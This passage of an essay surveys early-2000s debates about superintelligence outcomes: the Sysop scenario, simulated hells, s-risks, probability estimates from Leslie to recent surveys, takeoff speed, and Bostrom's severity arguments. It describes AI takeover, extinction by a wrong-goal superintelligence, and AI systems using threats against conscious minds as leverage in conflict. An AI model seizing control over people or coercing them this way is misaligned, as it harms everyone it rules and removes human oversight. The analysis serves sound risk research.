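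Corwin also asked why he couldn't leave. Yudkowsky replied that the starship would be made of matter the Sysop already controlled, and so would anything Corwin built when he arrived. Jim Fehlinger worried that the Sysop might change in some unforeseen way over an immense span of time, and asked whether people could leave it for good, alone, with a friend, or all together by unanimous decision. Yudkowsky answered that if the scheme broke down, a Friendly superintelligence would give it up and people could go, although torture and child abuse might then return to the universe. So people could leave only if the Sysop agreed that it had failed, because anyone who could leave freely could build a hell polis elsewhere.

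Others objected to a ruler nobody had chosen. A list member called den Otter compared the Sysop to a government that implanted chips in everyone to monitor and correct behaviour. Eugene Leitl complained that it would even prosecute thought crime. When another member protested at losing personal control, Yudkowsky replied that people have no control over their own quarks or neurons anyway, and that keeping control just means using the tool most likely to work. Atkins compared the Sysop to the American constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on it. But people could not amend the Sysop as Americans can amend their constitution, because only the Sysop could change itself.

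*Creating Friendly AI* treats such objections as factual claims. For example, if no single entity can be trusted with power, a Friendly AI will take that into account and let independent civilisations exist. This answers people who fear bad results, but not those who think people have a right to consent to their rulers even if the results are good, because their objection is not a prediction.

Atkins had written that a Sysop would create the most perfect universe possible. On SL4 in December 2001, Jeff Bone doubted that anyone could define such a universe in a way everybody would accept. He feared that concern for safety would override liberty and progress, but still called the institute's plan the best available.

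By then the institute was distancing itself from the idea. Atkins had said in August that it had removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website months earlier and now spoke of a "Transition Guide". That December, an exasperated Yudkowsky told the Extropians list to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked". He offered no new solution to the hell polis in that message, saying only that beliefs about the singularity did not depend on beliefs about the Sysop.

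### Whether simulated minds can suffer

A hell polis is horrific only if the minds inside it can feel. Robert Bradbury, provocatively and perhaps not quite seriously, denied that it mattered whether they could. He said he would go to a nearby brown dwarf, a body between a planet and a star in size, and turn it into a simulated land of carnage, suffering and death. He said the suffering would be only "virtual", and that the inhabitants were not real, so their opinions would not count.

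Bostrom answered the same day, "If you are injured, you know exactly where the harm is." He argued that a simulation is a physical event in the world that contains the computer, and that if the simulated beings are conscious, their well-being matters as much as that of beings with biological brains. He accepted a consequence that supports Leitl's complaint. A sufficiently powerful mind might think about a person in such detail that the person came into existence, and the mind would then have no more right to think certain thoughts than a parent has to maltreat a child.

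Bostrom's reply was conditional. It relied on an assumption he called substrate-independence, the view that a mind can be conscious whatever material it runs on, and he said that December that he assumed it without arguing for it. *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, his paper, likewise says that simulated people would be conscious if the simulation were fine-grained enough and a widely accepted position in the philosophy of mind were correct. The Sysop needed a test for consciousness to carry out its central duty, and nobody had one. When someone asked Yudkowsky how to detect consciousness, he wrote "I don't know" and said he would settle for whatever the Friendly AI came up with.

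Even if machines can be conscious, some intelligent programs might not be. In October 2004 a contributor to SL4 argued that human subjectivity is made up of biases and self-deceptions that evolved for social games, and that perfectly rational reasoners would lack them. If so, an economy run by such programs might contain little suffering or joy. But if any computer program can suffer, an accurate upload of a person surely can.

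### Why these outcomes seemed rarer than extinction

Such futures came up several times on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists in 2000 and 2001, mostly in arguments about the Sysop or about whether our world is a simulation. Bostrom gave them very little space in his 2002 list. He called the egoistic upload's world possibly "worse than worthless" in a parenthesis, and otherwise noted only that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

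In March 2001, Yudkowsky argued that such outcomes were unlikely because civilisation seemed to be on track for "either extermination or Friendliness". A Friendly AI would forbid anyone to simulate whole civilisations without regard for the people in them, and an unFriendly AI would leave nobody alive to do so. This fits his view that machines would not inherit human cruelty.

Bradbury asked what made him so sure, since a powerful elite might treat lesser minds however it liked. Bostrom thought a singleton might well forbid such simulations. But concluding that they almost never happen anywhere requires assuming that practically all advanced civilisations become the same kind of singleton. He considered this a real possibility and the one to hope for. That December the writer Damien Broderick raised a darker possibility, in which experimenters simulate every possible world, including worlds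 of unmitigated suffering.

Yudkowsky's two alternatives also leave out some bad futures that could arise without cruelty. An exterminating machine might simulate people in detail to predict their behavior, or simulate aliens it expects to meet. It would be as indifferent to their suffering as the paperclip maker is to human deaths. An almost Friendly machine, taught to keep every human being alive but given no proper idea of pain, might preserve people who would much rather be dead, whereas a machine with no interest in people would at least let them die.

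### Suffering risks

Researchers later called such futures suffering risks, or s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering in history. Under the definition in *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, a misaligned AI that wipes out humanity is not an s-risk, and neither is one that keeps people as pets and limits their growth without causing them immense suffering.

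*Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) divided the ways AI might lead to suffering into three types: a controlled AI that goes bad, a near miss, and an uncontrolled AI. The hell polis resembles the first, the machine that preserves people in pain is an example of the second, and the indifferent simulator belongs to the third. The paper recommended a "fail-safe" approach of identifying the worst futures and avoiding them, which might be much easier than getting everything right. A developer who can't fully specify a good world may still be able to prevent a failed AI from creating minds in pain.

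A February 2024 post in the Effective Altruism Forum's collection *S-risk* makes the related claim in its title that s-risks should get more focus if value is complex but disvalue is not. A good life requires many things, such as freedom, friendship and variety, and a machine that omits one of them may spoil the rest. Severe pain may make a life bad whatever else it contains. If so, a near miss is more likely to produce something terrible than something good. A near miss may still be unlikely, because most wrong goals may have nothing to do with minds.

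*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies s-risks as a special class of existential risk and gives the example of digital slavery, in which trillions of artificial minds do computational labour under terrible conditions. These minds are the same as Vinge's component minds, except that they are explicitly in distress. But the hell polis does not fit this classification well. If 999 polises flourish and one tortures trillions, civilisation has kept nearly all of its potential in Bostrom's sense, so no existential disaster has occurred. Yet the suffering may exceed all that in human history.

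The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) aims mainly to reduce s-risks, and it works mostly on preventing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. Conflict could produce suffering even if no machine is cruel. If an AI wants concessions from a rival that cares about conscious minds, it has a reason to threaten those minds, and it may have to carry out one threat to make the next credible. The center sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget, far less than companies spend on building AI.

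The worry about private hells has also returned in a form that doesn't involve polises. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* expects AI to cause explosive economic growth and a large increase in computing hardware. Private citizens already own many computers and have great freedom in what they run on them, and some future programs may be capable of being harmed. Yudkowsky had wanted the Sysop to watch home computers like these. A law against tormenting such programs would face the objection Bradbury made in 2001, that nobody can tell what other people's hardware is doing without taking it apart. Inspectors would also need the test for consciousness that Yudkowsky had hoped a Friendly AI would supply.

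## How likely each outcome was thought to be

Few of the people who described these disasters gave them a probability. Warwick gave none for his labour camps, nor did Yudkowsky for his hell polis. Most of the figures that circulated were for the end of humanity or of civilisation from any cause, and are easily mistaken for estimates of the danger from AI.

### The published figures

In 2000, Joy wrote that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and that Kurzweil thought we had "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

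Joy left out the time span of Leslie's estimate. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of Leslie's book, quotes him as saying that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". A few months earlier, Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, had put the risk over the same period at 40 percent. He first arrived at about 5 percent by considering nuclear war, disease, pollution and other dangers, including computers that might overtake humans. He then raised the figure to 40 percent because of the doomsday argument, which draws a conclusion about humanity's future from our position in its history rather than from how any particular disaster might happen.

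Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no date, and his figure covers all 23 entries on his list, including nuclear war, asteroids and a permanent failure to become posthuman. If the entries were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of only 1.2 percent to bring the total to 25 percent. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's total whether they thought AI was a minor danger or accounted for nearly all of the risk.

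In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. His estimate covered engineered diseases and other misuses of science as well as machines. De Garis gave no percentage but considered a war over artilects almost inevitable.

Participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008 gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100, with separate figures for AI. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the results in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

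| Source | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 article | Human extinction | 500 years | 40%, up from 5% |
| Leslie's 1996 book, in Times Higher Education | Human extinction | 500 years | About 30% |
| Kurzweil, in Joy, 2000 | Humanity fails to "make it through" | Not stated | Below 50% |
| De Garis, 2001 | War over artilects | This century | Almost inevitable |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Any existential disaster | Not stated | At least 25% |
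| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by superintelligent AI | To 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction from any cause | To 2100 | 19% (median) |

Leslie's figure in the last column is higher than Oxford's but covers a longer period, so it doesn't show that he was more worried than the people at Oxford. If the danger stays constant, his 30 percent over five centuries is about 7 percent per century, while Oxford's 19 percent over 92 years would reach 68 percent over five centuries. But the danger may not stay constant, and if nearly all of it comes from one new technology, Leslie's whole 30 percent could fall within this century.

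The forecasts also cover different events. A war that killed four billion people would fulfil de Garis's forecast, and probably Rees's, without causing extinction. A comfortable world that never became posthuman would count towards Bostrom's 25 percent but not Leslie's 30 percent.

These people also do not represent any larger group. Leslie and Rees wrote books about catastrophe, and the Oxford participants had chosen to spend four days discussing it. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat their results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

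### What the Oxford participants expected AI to do

The survey also asked about disasters that kill many people but not everyone. These are the median answers for some of the causes:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
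| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

AI was the only cause on the survey's list with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill the rest as well. For wars, the median for extinction was less than a seventh of the median for a billion deaths. The comparison is rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Still, the pattern fits an unstoppable superintelligence better than a war between people and robots, which would presumably leave survivors at least some of the time.

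The questions were all about deaths, so the survey has no figure for subjugation. Several participants added totalitarian world government when invited to name other risks.

### Bostrom's rankings

Bostrom did not divide his 25 percent among the entries on his list, but he ranked them within each class in rough order of probability. He offered the order as a basis for discussion. The bangs came out like this:

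1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. An accident with self-copying nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. A physics experiment that destroys the Earth
9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

Nick Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology first in his 2002 list of existential risks because he expected attackers to have the advantage. Nobody has yet built the kind of general assembler he had in mind, while AI has advanced a great deal, so anyone revising the list in 2026 would have good reason to move superintelligence above nanotechnology. In 2002 it was reasonable to expect either technology to arrive first.

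Bostrom thought the most likely shriek was an upload racing ahead of everyone else, followed by a superintelligence with flawed goals and then a repressive world government. He gave these scenarios "substantial probability". The upload scenario required uploads to come before human-level AI. Machines now do many kinds of intellectual work, and nobody has uploaded a human being, so the flawed superintelligence would probably rank first today.

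He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and saw reason to look more closely at crunches only if technological progress slowed substantially. He thought two of the whimpers, the evolutionary loss of value and conquest by aliens, had a significant probability, though he considered humanity very unlikely to meet aliens soon.

Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth in likelihood among the bangs and second among the shrieks, but he did not say whether bangs were more likely than shrieks. He therefore left open whether a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be more likely to kill people or to rule them, which was the subject of much of the debate. A later essay (Bostrom 2009) did not rank these outcomes either, but he wrote there that the century's most severe existential risks came from expected technologies, and named superintelligent machines alongside designer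 viruses and nanotechnology weapons.

### Adding up the dangers

Bostrom distinguished between a direct and an indirect way of estimating humanity's chances. The direct way is to give each possible disaster a probability and subtract the total from one. This requires answering questions such as whether superintelligence will come before advanced nanotechnology, and how much harder it is to build a defence against replicators than to build a replicator.

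The subtraction works only if the disasters exclude one another, for instance if each probability is the chance that a given disaster strikes first. Ten dangers of 12 percent each would add up to 120 percent, which is impossible. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all ten is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28 percent. Leslie had declined to combine his separate risks because the total could not exceed 100 percent. The Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell, who reviewed him in Times Higher Education, complained that actuaries have a standard method for this and that Leslie had merely told readers what he felt "inclined to say".

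Estimating the probabilities is harder than doing the arithmetic, because there are no records of past superintelligences like the records of deaths that actuaries use. Bostrom therefore also looked for indirect arguments, which rely on general features of the world and need fewer guesses about future machines.

### The silence of the sky

The universe contains an enormous number of planets, but astronomers see no sign that anyone has colonised any part of it, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across the galaxy must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this step the Great Filter.

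If there are ten billion suitable planets and only one in a hundred billion ever produces a civilisation like ours, we are probably alone, and the silence is no evidence about our future. If one in ten does, a billion civilisations have reached our stage and none has visibly gone further, which would be a very bad sign for our own future. Bostrom thought the evidence was consistent with a filter in our past, since several steps in evolution, such as the first self-copying molecules, might be improbable enough to be one. He thought that finding independent life on another planet would be bad news, especially if it was fairly advanced, because it would show that some of those early steps are easy and so make a filter ahead of us more likely.

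The Fermi paradox supports fears of superintelligence less than it supports other fears. A machine that killed its makers and turned everything it could reach into paperclips would spread through the galaxy, and if this had happened often, astronomers should see the results. A civilisation that destroyed itself with weapons would leave nothing to see. Vinge made a similar comparison when he replied to his critics in 1998, writing that intelligence as "a self-lethal adaptation" would explain the silence better than the singularity would.

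Our own survival so far is also weak evidence of safety, since only survivors can ask the question.

### The doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter discovered the argument that changed Leslie's mind. It compares two hypotheses, which *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books, calls Doom Soon and Doom Delayed. Leslie estimated that about one in ten of all humans ever born are alive now. If humanity ends soon, we live at a fairly ordinary point in its history. If it lasts for many centuries or settles the galaxy, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we do, which would make our position very unusual. According to the argument, we should be reluctant to believe we are that unusual.

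Our position is a thousand times as likely under Doom Soon, with a probability of one in ten rather than one in 10,000. To update an estimate, one multiplies its odds by this factor. Leslie's initial 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, which become 1,000 to 19, or a 98 percent chance of doom. Leslie settled on 40 percent, which corresponds to a factor of only about 13, so he gave the argument much less than its full weight.

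The result also depends on the initial estimate, which the argument does not supply. The London Review of Books illustrates this with a medical test. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and the test also wrongly picks out about a hundred of the others, someone who tests positive still has less than a 1 percent chance of being ill. Likewise, if the initial chance of doom from AI were one in a million, a factor of a thousand would raise it only to about one in a thousand.

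Bostrom thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory, but that our situation did not meet some of its conditions. Applying it to AI is particularly hard because it is unclear whose births to count. A takeover in which AI quickly kills every human and then fills the galaxy with thinking machines is Doom Delayed if the machines count, but Doom Soon if only humans do. We therefore can't use the argument to divide the danger between extinction and replacement without first deciding whether machines belong in the same group as people.

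Bostrom also took his argument that we might be living in a simulation as a hint that a future with many free, wealthy individuals who have humanlike motives was less likely, since some of them would probably run simulations of people like us. If he was right, this counts against one of the more attractive posthuman futures, but we can't tell from it which of the others to expect.

### Good stories and boring ones

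The good-story bias that makes Warwick's camps seem realistic also affects how people compare a robot war with sudden extinction. Suppose someone feels that the war is ten times as likely as sudden extinction. If films have made the war seem fifty times more likely than it is, sudden extinction is five times as likely as the war. Bostrom thought correcting for the bias might also raise the total probability of disaster, because people may entirely dismiss disasters that would make dull stories.

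Nobody has measured the factor of fifty or any alternative to it. Bostrom called the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. In one survey he cited, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten best in their field, but other research suggested that the public judges everyday risks fairly well. It is also unclear which disasters count as boring. The paperclip machine's fame shows that it makes an excellent story, while a slow loss of influence over institutions makes a much duller one. A strict correction for good-story bias might therefore favour gradual disempowerment over the wrong-goal scenario that Bostrom took more seriously.

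A better reason to doubt a long war with robots is that the machines would have to stay close to human ability throughout. People could easily defeat much weaker machines and would have little chance against much stronger ones. If the machines improve quickly, they will be close to human ability for only a short time.

### How the speed of takeoff changes the order

The speed of takeoff also affects how likely the other outcomes are. In a hard takeoff, a mistake in the first machine's goal may be impossible to correct, but machines would not have time to gradually displace people from the economy. In a slow takeoff, people can find and repair many mistakes, but they could also lose their jobs, skills and bargaining power over several decades.

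A simple example shows how much depends on this. Let *h* be the probability of a hard takeoff. Suppose that extinction through a wrong goal has a 30 percent chance after a hard takeoff and a 3 percent chance after a slow one, while displacement through competition has chances of 2 and 20 percent. The overall probabilities are then

- **Extinction:** 30*h* + 3(1 − *h*) percent
- **Displacement:** 2*h* + 20(1 − *h*) percent

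Someone who thinks *h* is 80 percent gets about 25 percent for extinction and 6 percent for displacement. Someone who thinks it is 10 percent gets about 6 percent for extinction and 18 percent for displacement. Extinction becomes the more likely of the two when *h* rises above about 38 percent. These two people could agree about everything that happens after each kind of takeoff and still rank the dangers in opposite ways, roughly as Yudkowsky and Hanson did.

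A hard takeoff makes rule by a single owner or upload more likely, because one project can get far ahead, while a slow takeoff makes dependence on machines more likely. Either could lead to war. In de Garis's scenario, two camps take decades to form and arm, but Vinge imagined a war caused by the speed of the transition. Two states are each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence will win for good. As the race shrinks to its final hours, they spy on each other and take enormous chances. Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event" and one of the few developments that would be really deadly. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he considered far safer.

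AI has so far improved over years rather than hours, which is evidence against the view that a machine would go from well below human ability to far above it in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do all of the research that improves them, because they cannot do that yet.

### The case that superintelligence was not coming

All of these estimates would be much lower if nobody could build a superintelligence. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that people who predicted superintelligence had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which break down for reasons people can't always work out. Someone would have to write the software that starts the process, he wrote, and humans had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He thought believers avoided this difficulty by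 hoping that computers would somehow become smart on their own.

In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, Jaron Lanier saw no evidence that computing power was growing fast enough to overcome the problems of software without further, unforeseen intellectual achievements. He thought a "Planet of Help Desks" was a more likely future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*.

Lanier also objected to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversing with both. He expected a program to pass within years, but argued that it could do so because the judge had become less demanding. He thought this was already happening: Americans borrowed money they did not need because simple credit-rating programs rewarded it, and in his view they were acting stupidly to make the software seem smart.

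John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid replied directly to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accused technological prophets of tunnel vision, of projecting one technology forward and ignoring everything around it. They wrote that such forecasters count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million". In 1940, a physicist at Caltech predicted that uranium would soon heat every house and power family rockets. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but there were about 100.

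Brown and Duguid thought society could act as the brake Joy could not find. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests, boycotts and regulators held it back. One company earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up in other crops. They also argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills its host too efficiently destroys the environment it needs, and people can organise against it.

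On intelligent robots, they wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or linguistic competence of a five-year-old. They cited Humanoids 2000, a conference at MIT where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five and collectively answered zero. Such estimates depended heavily on which experts were asked, since Moravec, as distinguished a roboticist as any, had published a book the year before in which he expected robots to displace humans.

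Sid Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, was more sympathetic to Joy, though he disagreed with most of Joy's analysis and doubted that technologists were inevitably creating monsters. He welcomed the debate and thought engineers had a duty to join it, but he did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

### The critics of Vinge

The critics in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* mostly accepted that machines could reach human-level intelligence, but doubted what Vinge thought would happen next. The philosopher Max More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not redesigned their own minds. He argued that a machine that thought faster would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and get other people to cooperate. More expected impressive acceleration, perhaps over decades, but no sudden break.

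The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether very intelligent machines would want to dominate everything. He remarked that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly want different things. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on a neutron star, but he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might, unfortunately, still be stuck on Earth with humans.

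Sandberg doubted that any invention would give its first owner unlimited power. The United States once had the only atomic bombs but could not prevent other countries from building their own. A superintelligence, too, would have predecessors and competitors.

Vinge claimed that the world after the singularity was unknowable, which would have ruled out any estimate of how likely each outcome was. After several critics attacked this claim, he softened it somewhat, saying that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list, wrote that this change had mostly satisfied him.

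### Which objections have lasted

The claims about language have not held up. As of December 2026, AI models converse fluently in dozens of languages, write software, learn new tasks from a few examples and show far more common sense than Brown and Duguid thought machines would have for a long time. Lanier was right that nobody knew how to write an intelligent program line by line, and nobody has done so since. Developers instead wrote programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data, which is close to the hope he found absurd. These methods were also the kind of unforeseen achievement that he said hardware alone could not replace.

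His warning about the Turing test still applies to conversation, where people easily credit a program with more understanding than it has, but not to mathematics, where the validity of a proof doesn't depend on the reader's generosity. AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

In 1998 Vinge suggested that the singularity might fail to arrive because of a law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would add the same fixed amount, so a million-fold increase would add only about twenty times that amount. One sign of the law would be a series of painful software disasters. If engineers instead turned to less predictable, biological methods for very large systems, he thought the singularity was probably on its way,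 and that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in terms borrowed from animals. Neural networks, which people train rather than design in detail, took over image recognition in 2012. Vinge's other sign that the singularity was coming, lasting unemployment caused by technology, is harder to judge because jobs that disappear in one trade may reappear in another.

The objections about the physical and social world have held up better. In 2001 Brown and Duguid complained that nobody knew how to get from computer simulations of nanotechnology to working systems. No general assembler exists today, so estimates that rely on one to give a new superintelligence physical power within days still depend on a machine that nobody has built. More's point about experiments and institutions also remains a serious reason to expect a slower transition, though it weakens as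 machines come to run laboratories and companies themselves. Society has restrained technology less reliably than Brown and Duguid hoped. A company that refuses AI may lose to one that uses it, a risk shoppers did not face in refusing genetically modified food.

Suppose a sceptic in 2001 gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving this century, a 50 percent chance of being able to take over if it arrived, and a takeover a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. Multiplying these gives a 2.5 percent chance of disaster. If progress since then has convinced her that superintelligence is 90 percent likely, that figure rises to 22.5 percent, even with her other two estimates unchanged. Those two estimates still keep the result well below 90 percent, and better AI does not by itself settle either of them.

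### Surveys and forecasting records since 2022

Questions in modern surveys are narrower than Bostrom's, but the answers still vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists argued with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to close this gap.

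*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This equals the Oxford median from 2008, but the newer question covers more outcomes because it includes some kinds of subjugation.

One way to choose between groups that disagree is to check their past forecasts. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars of annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count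 the companies had passed 100 billion by July. Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, although Brown and Duguid's complaint about prophets who expect too much too soon does fit the history of nuclear power and nanotechnology.

This is a reason to distrust a low estimate of extinction if it depends on AI advancing slowly. A superforecaster who expected rapid progress to be safe has less reason to revise their estimate. Todd's scores don't measure whether rapid progress would be safe, and if the pessimists are right, later scores are unlikely to show it in time to be useful. Bostrom noted in 2002 that betting on human extinction would be foolish because the winner could never collect.

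## How severity was compared, and what that implied for choices

To decide which danger to work on first, people needed to know how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it was. They seldom said what they were measuring when they compared severity, and they sometimes disagreed about which outcome was worst because they were measuring different things.

### Three measures

One can ask how much an outcome harms people now alive, how many future human lives it prevents (counting uploads as human), or how much of what is valuable it destroys, whoever would have carried that value. The answers depend heavily on details, so it helps to fix four definite futures:

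- **Extinction:** a machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.
- **Subjugation:** ten billion people at a time live comfortably on Earth as a machine's wards, and nobody does anything worthwhile with the rest of the universe.
- **Replacement:** people now alive retire on Moravec's pension and have no children. Happy, conscious machines inherit everything.
- **Mass suffering:** people flourish and settle the galaxy, but the owners of a few sealed computers torment so many minds that the suffering outweighs everything good.

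| | Harm to people now alive | Future human lives lost | Value lost, whoever carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Worst | Joint worst | Second worst |
| Subjugation | Second worst | Third | Third |
| Replacement | Little | Joint worst | Least |
| Mass suffering | Little | Least | Worst |

The severity ranking of replacement varies the most. Someone who counts human lives finds it as bad as extinction, while Moravec, who cared about what the heirs would be like, could call it a success. Someone who counts only the lives that are never lived would rank mass suffering as the mildest of the four outcomes, but someone who also subtracts suffering from the total would rank it as the worst.

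The ranking of these outcomes depends on their details. If humanity's successors feel nothing, replacement destroys as much value as extinction. If a machine keeps people now alive in pain and prevents them from dying, mass suffering becomes the worst outcome for them too.

Subjugation is hard to rank by severity because the people kept as wards are comfortable. It harms people now alive only if freedom matters to them apart from comfort. In 2001 Yudkowsky summed up what he wanted from a Friendly AI as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Coercion is a separate evil on that list, but the list gives no way to decide how much coercion to accept to prevent a death.

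### *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many future lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, compared with 10¹⁷ for a human brain. The supercluster could then support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷, or 10³⁸, human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom put at roughly 10²⁹ a second.

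For readers who doubted that a computer could run a mind, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological people around each star. That gives 10²³ people alive at a time, and more than ten trillion lives lost for every second of delay. The ten billion wards on Earth are one ten-trillionth of the number who could have been alive at once. Anyone who measures outcomes this way will see almost no difference between permanent confinement to Earth and extinction.

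Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. He held this even though, by these numbers, reaching the stars one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste a tiny part of what they offer, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, 1 percent of that time is 10 million years, so he judged that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

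If only biological people are counted, a ten-year delay in expanding into space loses about 10²² lives. One percentage point of extinction risk loses 10²⁸ on average, a million times as many. Bostrom wrote that safety should therefore be the utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since shifted to reflect this priority. *Astronomical waste*, an online encyclopedia entry, points out that writers now typically use the phrase for the cost of never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of expanding late.

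The figure of 10 million years assumes that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. If the future is discounted by 1 percent a year, a one-year delay reduces its value by 1 percent, and cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies only a year or two of delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting for moral purposes, but governments use it when they decide what to build.

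The argument also depends on counting a person who never exists as a loss. Many people don't believe that anyone is worse off because a possible person was never born, so they would leave most of the 10³⁸ lives out of the calculation.

### Maxipok and maximin

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom had already proposed a rule for making choices, which he called maxipok. The rule was to make an "okay" future, meaning any future without an existential disaster, as likely as possible. He presented it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and accepted that they have other moral aims as well.

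Bostrom contrasted his own rule with maximin, which tells people to choose the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. Maximin gives absurd advice here. Whatever people do, they might all die tomorrow, for example if a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy reaches the Earth. The worst case of every action therefore includes extinction, and the actions differ only in how much people enjoy themselves before it comes. Maximin implies, Bostrom wrote, that "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

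Maxipok avoids this because it depends on how likely disaster is. Suppose a cautious plan has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction and a careless one a 30 percent chance. Maximin ranks them equally, since both could end in extinction, but maxipok ranks the cautious plan higher.

Maxipok sorts outcomes into okay and not okay and ignores differences within each group. Under this rule, a 9 percent chance of a galaxy full of tormented minds is better than a 10 percent chance of painless extinction, because the chance of a not-okay outcome is lower. Few people would make that choice after thinking about what those minds would suffer. The rule works best when the possible disasters are about equally bad, and the four futures above show that they often are not.

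It also ranks a 90 percent chance of a barely acceptable future above an 89 percent chance of a magnificent one. Two works from 2025 focus on this difference. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the probability of surviving this century's catastrophes multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. "Surviving" here means avoiding a near-total loss of value.

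Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with an 80 percent chance of survival and a future that, if people survive, would be 10 percent as good as the best they could feasibly achieve. Removing every threat to survival would raise expected value by 2 percent of that best future's value (20 percent of 10 percent). Making the future as good as possible, at the same chance of survival, would raise it by 72 percent (80 percent of the missing 90), which is 36 times as much. Improving the future from 10 to just 12.5 percent of the best would add as much expected value as removing every threat to survival.

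The result depends on the 10 percent figure, a value judgement that nobody can check. *Introducing Better Futures* suggests that a common-sense utopia, a world like ours without its obvious flaws, might be far closer in value to the present than to the best futures. Someone who thinks such a utopia would achieve most of what matters will put the figure at 80 or 90 percent, and the case for working on quality mostly disappears. At 90 percent, solving the survival problem adds 18 percent and perfecting the future adds only 8.

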